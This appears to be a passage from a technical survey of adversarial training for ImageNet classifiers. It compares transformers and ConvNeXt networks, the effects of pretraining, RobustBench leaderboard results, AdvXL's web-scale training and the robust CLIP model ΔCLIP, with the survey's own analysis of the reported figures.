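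To find a good training method, they added techniques one at a time to a Swin-S. Its robust accuracy was 48.7% with none of them, 49.7% with RandAugment and 54.9% after adding mixup. Label smoothing then raised it to 55.4% and weight averaging to 55.6%. The test used 1,000 images, so weight averaging led to just two more correct classifications, and only mixup had a clearly measurable effect. Stronger weight decay, which Debenedetti and colleagues had recommended, lowered robust accuracy by up to 1.7 points.

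Larger networks were more robust in every family. On RobustBench, going from the base to the large size, which has slightly more than twice as many weights, adds 2.7 points for ConvNeXt and 3.4 for Swin. On CIFAR-10, the Livermore scaling law predicts a gain of only about 0.7 points from doubling the size of a WRN-70-16. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but increasing network size still seems to improve robustness more on ImageNet.

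Adversarial training had mixed effects on accuracy on unattacked pictures outside the usual test set. For a Swin-B, it lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 13.1% on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because they are difficult for classifiers. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, accuracy fell from 25.5% to 15.5%. But it rose from 32.4% to 39.3% on sketches and from 46.6% to 53.5% on a set that includes art and cartoons. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, which drawings preserve, but that this doesn't help with new viewpoints or uncommon objects.

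### Transformers and modern convolutional networks

They write in the abstract of their study that adversarial training works especially well on transformers, and both leading networks on the RobustBench table are transformers. ConvNeXt is a good test of whether attention is the reason, because it is about as modern as Swin but uses only convolutions. The next table pairs networks of similar size that the same team trained with the same method, and gives their results on RobustBench's 5,000 images. The networks from Singh and colleagues have the convolutional stem.

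| Team and size | Transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, small | XCiT: 41.78% | 44.40% |
| Singh and colleagues, small | ViT: 48.08% | 49.46% |
| Singh and colleagues, base | ViT: 54.66% | 56.14% |
| Liu and colleagues, base | Swin: 56.16% | 55.82% |
| Liu and colleagues, large | Swin: 59.56% | 58.48% |

ConvNeXt wins three of the five comparisons, and Swin leads by only 17 images at the base size, so a network does not need attention to score highly. In the body of their study, Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are competitive and that other features of modern networks matter most, which fits this finding better than their abstract does.

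The network's layout seems to be one of those features. Singh and colleagues also trained an "isotropic" ConvNeXt, which keeps one grid size throughout, like a ViT, but uses convolution instead of attention. With patch layers, it scored 44.2% and the ViT-S scored 44.0%, so replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference. The ordinary ConvNeXt, which shrinks its grid in stages, scored 48.6% with about the same amount of computation per image, though it has about a quarter more weights, which may account for part of the lead. With the convolutional stem, the ViT-S scored 48.1% and the isotropic ConvNeXt 45.9%, but the ViT-S was still behind the ordinary ConvNeXt. Swin also shrinks its grid in stages, and in Liu and colleagues' tests its base version scored 57.3%, compared with 49.7% for a ViT-B.

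The accuracy that older convolutional networks lose through their design is harder to estimate. In the ARES tests, a ResNet-152 scored 46.7% and a somewhat smaller ConvNeXt-S scored 54.3%. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that Liu and colleagues trained at least one of their ResNets with a shorter schedule, SGD and weaker augmentation. If they trained the ResNet-152 the same way, some of the 7.6-point gap comes from training. Peng and colleagues reached 48.94% with a ResNet-like network, WRN-101-2, by changing its depth, width and activation. The ConvNeXt-T with stem scores slightly higher with little more than a quarter of the weights.

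Singh and colleagues write that their networks outperform those of Liu and colleagues. At the base size, their best ConvNeXt scored 56.28%, classifying six more images correctly than Liu and colleagues' Swin-B after less training. At the large size, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L classified 39 fewer images correctly than Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L. Neither ℓ∞ result is strong evidence for one training method over the other.

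### Pretraining on ImageNet-21K

Ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-1K raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points for the ConvNeXt-T and by 9.9 for the ViT-S with stem. Each comparison used the same architecture and photographs, so the gain is due to the initial weights. However, Singh and colleagues measured the gain after 50 epochs of adversarial training, and a network that starts from random weights might catch up if it trained for longer.

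Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that a network trained from scratch can become about as robust as a pretrained one, but takes longer. They compared a Swin-B trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes. The first reached a robust accuracy of 57.3% and the second 57.4%. The pretrained network was already close to this level after 100 epochs, much sooner than the network trained from scratch.

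The other two teams also found no benefit from the larger dataset. Singh and colleagues did no better when they started adversarial training from ImageNet-21K weights than from ImageNet-1K weights. Mo and colleagues tried both starting points for transformers on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, either kind of pretraining raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average, because a ViT that started from random weights could not fit the attacked training images. But ImageNet-21K gave slightly less robustness than ImageNet-1K.

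The extra data helps a great deal on unattacked pictures. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised an ordinary ViT-L's average accuracy over the ten ARES test sets from 35.4% to 57.4%. The contrast is probably because all three teams pretrained in the ordinary way and introduced attacks only afterwards, on a smaller dataset. Adversarial training then has to replace the faint patterns the network had learned to rely on. These experiments don't show what would happen if a network trained on attacked versions of all 14 million pictures, or of the billion web images that other researchers have used.

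Liu and colleagues tried two further starting points, and both did worse than training from scratch. A Swin-B that started from SimMIM, which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of pictures, reached 55.9%, compared with 57.3% from scratch. A ViT-B that started from the image half of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, reached 42.8%, compared with 49.7% from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that the CLIP weights no longer fit once separated from the text half, so the network has to rebuild them during adversarial training.

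### MIMIR, MeanSparse and the leaderboard since 2023

*MIMIR* (2023) adds attacks to the pretraining stage. It attacks a training picture, hides some of its patches and feeds the rest to the network. A second, temporary network is trained to reconstruct the original, unattacked picture from the first network's output, so the first network has to keep the information that describes the picture and discard the attacker's changes. A penalty also limits the mutual information between the attacked picture and the first network's internal description of it, which is roughly how much of the attacked picture could be recovered from that description. Pretraining uses no labels and is followed by a second stage of adversarial training with labels.

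The MIMIR Swin-L ranks first in the table that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software, with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. It classifies six more images correctly under attack than the Swin-L from Liu and colleagues, and 15 fewer without an attack. At the base size, the MIMIR model classifies 13 fewer images correctly under attack, for a robust accuracy of 55.90%, and 23 more without an attack. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence on ImageNet that this kind of pretraining produces a more robust network than adversarial training alone.

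MeanSparse, which replaces values near the mean inside a trained network, seemed to do much better. With it, the Swin-L from Liu and colleagues scored 62.12% under AutoAttack. But the RobustBench table lists the altered network at 58.92%, 0.64 points below the unaltered one. The table doesn't list the attack used for this figure, but for the two CIFAR-10 networks with MeanSparse it gives the scores under the adaptive attack, so 58.92% is very probably an adaptive result too. If so, AutoAttack overstated the network's robustness by 3.2 points. The table also lists a ConvNeXt-L at 58.22% with MeanSparse and 58.48% without it.

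MixedNUTS combines a robust Swin-L with a later version of ConvNeXt that was not adversarially trained, and reaches 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher and its robust accuracy 1.1 points lower than those of the Swin-L from Liu and colleagues, a trade-off similar to the one on CIFAR-10.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trains on ordinary photographs, with no attacked images, and penalizes large gradients of the loss. Its training recipe is based on the one from Liu and colleagues. An attacker with a small budget ε can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so the penalty should limit what the attacker can do. RobustBench lists the resulting Swin-B at 51.56% robust and 77.76% clean accuracy, compared with 56.16% and 76.16% for the adversarially trained version. The estimate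 of the loss increase holds only where the loss is close to linear, which may be why the network is almost five points less robust.

In February 2025, seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on the RobustBench leaderboard were either trained by Liu and colleagues in one study or built on the Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L from that study. A May 2026 copy of the leaderboard has no entries from papers dated after September 2024. As of August 2025, RobustBench's public code had last changed on 31 March of that year, according to an index of software projects. A lack of new entries may therefore partly explain why the leaderboard has changed little since 2023.

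## ImageNet models trained on a billion web images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report the highest known robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Their model, ViT-g/14, is a Vision Transformer with about a billion weights. The result is more than 11 points above the 59.56% of Swin-L, but it isn't on the RobustBench leaderboard. They trained the network on attacked versions of more than a billion captioned web pictures and then on attacked ImageNet photographs. Earlier teams had gained no robustness from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but they had introduced attacks only after pretraining.

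### Cheap pretraining and expensive fine-tuning

The method, AdvXL, has two stages. Pretraining covers almost all the samples and uses small images and an attack of one or two PGD steps. Fine-tuning is much shorter and uses full-size images and a three-step attack.

Small images take much less computation because the network has fewer patches to process. With patches 14 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image has 256 patches and an 84-pixel image has 36, so a pass through the network with the smaller image takes about a seventh as much computation.

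Wang, Li and colleagues compared shrinking the images with hiding some of their patches. They pretrained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K for 200 epochs with each method, then fine-tuned it on full-size images. The table gives accuracy in percent, and robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Pictures in pretraining | Relative cost | Clean | Robust (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size (224 pixels) | 1 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
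| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| One block of patches kept | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Random quarter of patches kept | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |

Shrinking the images worked best, probably because it keeps the whole scene and loses only fine detail. Pretraining with a one-step or a three-step attack gave the same final robust accuracy, 52.5%. In fine-tuning, one step gave 50.6% and three gave 52.5%. Without fine-tuning, the network pretrained at 112 pixels had a robust accuracy of only 39.3%, and using the same computation for more pretraining gave much worse results than fine-tuning did.

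The published cost figures fit a simple rule:

cost = samples × cost of one forward pass × (attack steps + 1)

ViT-g/14 trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels with two attack steps, then on 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336, both with three steps. By this rule, the 84-pixel pretraining took about 91% of the computation. Pretraining at 224 pixels with three attack steps would have made the total computation about 8.5 times as large. Wang, Li and colleagues report a reduction of about 20 times, which fits the rule only if the full-size images are 336 pixels wide.

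The actual run used about 12 times as much compute as Swin-L's adversarial training. At full size and strength, it would have used about 100 times as much at 224 pixels, or about 250 times by the published estimate. The rule leaves out the backward passes. By the Livermore team's counting method, the run took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, about twice as many as their best CIFAR-10 network took.

Pretraining on small images may have lowered ViT-g/14's accuracy. It was pretrained with 36 patches per image, the same number as the ViT-B/16 pretrained on 96-pixel images, which ended up 4.6 points less robust than the ViT-B/16 pretrained at full size. Whether the loss is as large with a billion images is unknown, because nobody has done the full-size run.

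### Captions instead of class labels

Web pictures don't come with ImageNet labels, but many have captions. AdvXL uses these captions through the text half of a CLIP model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The image network learns to turn each picture into a similar list that matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. For picture i and caption j, the match is

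p(i, j) = softmax over j of [ cos(picture i, caption j) / τ ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax favours the best match. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of p for the correct caption and the same quantity calculated by matching each caption against all the pictures.

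Suppose a picture of a beagle has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, 0.20 to a caption about a fox and 0.10 to one about a bridge. If the temperature τ is 0.05, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the picture-to-caption loss is 0.14. An attacker who swaps the first two similarities raises the loss to 2.14. The rest works like ordinary adversarial training, with the captions in a batch replacing a fixed list of classes.

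The text encoder came from the same group's earlier CLIP training and stayed frozen, so only the image network was trained. The size of the text encoder hardly affected robust accuracy, which for a ViT-L/16 was 62.2% with a base or large encoder and 62.3% with a huge one. Fine-tuning then used 38.4 million ImageNet-1K samples, equal to 30 passes through the dataset.

A caption can describe several objects and how they relate, while an ImageNet label names one. This extra information may help the network, but AdvXL's experiments don't compare captions with class labels on the same pictures.

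### Data, size and computation

The next table shows how accuracy changed with network size, dataset and pretraining length. ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1K. LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images with fairly light filtering, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion, selected from 12.8 billion candidates. After pretraining, every network trained on the same 38.4 million full-size ImageNet-1K samples. Operation counts are the published figures, in units of 10¹⁹, and accuracies are in percent.

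| Network | Pretraining data | Pretraining samples | Operations | Clean | Robust (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
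| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Two comparisons each change only one thing. Replacing ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-21K raised the ViT-L/16's robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the same training compute. The network trained on each picture about 20 times instead of about 200, so more varied pictures helped even without longer training. Tripling the number of samples drawn from ImageNet-21K then added 2.2 points.

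The effect of network size depended on the data. Moving from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 added only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K, although it more than tripled the computation. On ImageNet-21K, with longer pretraining, the same move added 2.2 points. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of size, because the larger model also used a two-step attack in pretraining and, on ImageNet-21K, smaller images.

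Computation alone can't explain the gains. The ViT-H/14 trained on ImageNet-1K used more computation than the ViT-L/16 trained for 789 million samples on ImageNet-21K, but was 3.4 points less robust. With nearly equal computation, the ViT-L/16 trained on LAION-400M beat the ViT-H/14 trained on ImageNet-21K by 1.7 points. As in the Livermore study, a smaller network trained on more data can be more robust for the same amount of computation.

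The largest gains are harder to attribute to any one change. Robust accuracy rose by 13.5 points from the ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1K to the ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B, and the two single-factor comparisons account for only 3.6 points. The move to LAION-400M changed the dataset, the labels and the number of samples at once, and the move to DataComp-1B also changed the network. Wang, Li and colleagues mention that longer training on ImageNet-1K brought diminishing gains for the ViT-L/16, but they give no figures. Training a ViT-H/14 on billions of samples from a small dataset would show how much of the final gain requires new images rather than more training on the same ones.

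The ranking of architectures changed with scale. On ImageNet-1K, a ConvNeXt-B beat a ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points, but after pretraining on LAION-400M, a ViT-L/16 beat a ConvNeXt-L by 3.7. The ViT-L/16 has more weights, which may explain part of its lead. Swin could not be pretrained on 112-pixel images without changes, because the grid in its last stage would be smaller than its attention window.

### Whether the gains level off

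The gains flattened on ImageNet-1K, where the largest network was barely better than the second largest, but they stayed steady as the data grew. Robust accuracy rose by about 2.8 points for each doubling of computation between the longer ImageNet-21K run and the LAION-400M run of the ViT-L/16, and at about the same rate between the LAION-400M run and the ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B.

At that rate, ten times as much computation would add more than nine points, compared with about two and a half on CIFAR-10 under the Livermore law. But the trend comes from three runs, each on a different dataset, so it isn't a scaling law for computation alone. Continuing it might require another dataset several times larger and more varied than the last.

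The final step, from ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14, weakly suggests that progress is slowing. Both models trained on the same data, and the larger one used 60% more computation. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 1.2 points higher, and its clean accuracy was the same, at 83.9%. The gain in robust accuracy amounts to only 60 test images, so its exact size is uncertain.

### The AutoAttack results

Wang, Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, following RobustBench. They trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 but also ran the same ℓ2 and ℓ1 tests as Singh and colleagues, whose ConvNeXt-L appears below at two image sizes. Accuracies are in percent, and the widths for the two AdvXL networks are from the last training stage.

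| Network | Picture width | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 224 | 78.9 | 59.6 | n/a | n/a |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | 224 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | 320 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| ViT-H/14 (AdvXL) | 336 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 336 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

ViT-g/14's robust accuracy is 11.4 points higher than Swin-L's, which means it classifies about 570 more pictures correctly under attack. The standard error of its score is 0.64 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference. ViT-g/14 also keeps about 85% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 75% for Swin-L, so its higher clean accuracy accounts for only part of the gain.

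Larger pictures probably added a point or two to ViT-g/14's ℓ∞ score. Testing the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its ℓ∞ score by 1.7 points, and its ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores by much more. A fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget limits the total change to the picture, so the attacker has to spread that change over more pixels when the picture is larger. The ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels is therefore the fairest comparison for ViT-g/14, which still leads it by 11.6 points against ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 against ℓ2 and 12.9 against ℓ1.

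No independent AutoAttack test of either AdvXL network is known, and RobustBench's highest ImageNet score is still 59.68%. Another team could run one without retraining the networks, because the code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), provides the weights for both networks and the AutoAttack script.

But an outside group has found the same networks robust on other tasks. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) used them as the image encoder in LLaVA, a language model that can describe pictures and answer questions about them. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote. Under attack at 4/255, the score fell from 126.5 to 3.6 with OpenAI's ordinary CLIP as the encoder, and from 110.4 to 76.6 with ViT-g/14. This supports the claim that ViT-g/14 is robust, though it can't confirm the 71.0%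 figure.

### Ordinary pretraining on web images

Training on web-scale data does not produce this kind of robustness unless the training includes attacks. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images without attacks. CLIP classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but none of the 1,000 images attacked at 4/255.

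The scaling study by Zimmerli and colleagues found that models trained on more data were more robust. This does not necessarily conflict with the result above, because the study measured robustness differently and its attacks, which included colour shifts, blurring and artistic versions of the pictures, did not use the model's gradients.

The measure was the attack success rate, the share of the pictures a model labels correctly that it gets wrong after the attack. If a model with 80% clean accuracy loses a tenth of its correct answers, the attack success rate is 10% and the model's robust accuracy is 72%. The attack success rate therefore removes most of the effect of clean accuracy, while robust accuracy includes it.

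The best model in the study, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%. ViT-g/14's figures work out to a success rate of 15.4% under AutoAttack, and OpenAI's CLIP had a rate of 100% under the white-box attack. DINOv2-G faced much weaker attacks than ViT-g/14, so its lower rate does not necessarily mean it is more robust. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks for future work.

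Even against these attacks, the benefit of more data nearly disappeared after controlling for model size. In a joint fit of data and model size, ten times as many training images lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 12.5 points. The quality of the images seemed to matter more than their number. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, did slightly better than two SigLIP models trained on roughly 155 times as much data.

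Newer vision-language models are also vulnerable to gradient attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD lowered the accuracy of both LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about images. Llama's accuracy fell less, but it started lower.

### Adversarially trained foundation models

To build a robust model that others could adapt to many tasks, Wang, Xie and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and the Livermore laboratory trained a CLIP model against attacks from the start and called it ΔCLIP. They trained it on DataComp-1B in three stages: 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels with two attack steps, 512 million at 224 pixels with three, and 128 million at 336 pixels with four. The attack budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 cluster.

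ΔCLIP needs no ImageNet labels. It classifies a picture "zero-shot" by choosing the class whose description matches the picture best. The table compares it with ordinary CLIP and with TeCoA and FARE, two methods that start from ordinary CLIP and briefly train it on attacked ImageNet pictures. Robust accuracy is measured at 4/255 under two APGD attacks, on 1,000 pictures from each dataset.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-10, robust | Stanford Cars, robust |
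|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 29.7% | 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 27.2% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 88.0% |

ΔCLIP's ImageNet score is about the same as Swin-L's, although Swin-L trained directly on the labelled classes and was tested with the full AutoAttack. ΔCLIP's advantage over TeCoA and FARE is greatest on datasets unlike ImageNet, such as Stanford Cars, which tests recognition of car models. This suggests that brief adversarial training on ImageNet mainly improves robustness on images like those in ImageNet. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because ΔCLIP is a larger network and uses larger images than TeCoA and FARE.

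ΔCLIP isn't robust on every dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, it scored 37.8% without an attack and 5.0% with one. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet is only 1.8 points below that of OpenAI's CLIP, but OpenAI's network is smaller and learned from fewer pictures. An ordinary network of ΔCLIP's size would probably score higher than OpenAI's, so the 1.8-point gap understates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

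Robust pretraining also made later adversarial training possible. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to adversarially train LLaVA itself, training failed completely with ordinary CLIP as the image encoder but worked with ΔCLIP. Adversarial training then raised the ΔCLIP version's accuracy on a set of questions about images from 41.1% to 52.4% under attack at 8/255.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why attacks during pretraining might matter. It studies simplified transformers on classification tasks in which each class consists of random points around a centre. The transformer learns each new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. The paper proves that adversarial pretraining makes it optimally robust on unseen tasks, while ordinary pretraining does not, even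 with unlimited data. Adversarial pretraining can still lower clean accuracy in this setting, however much data there is.
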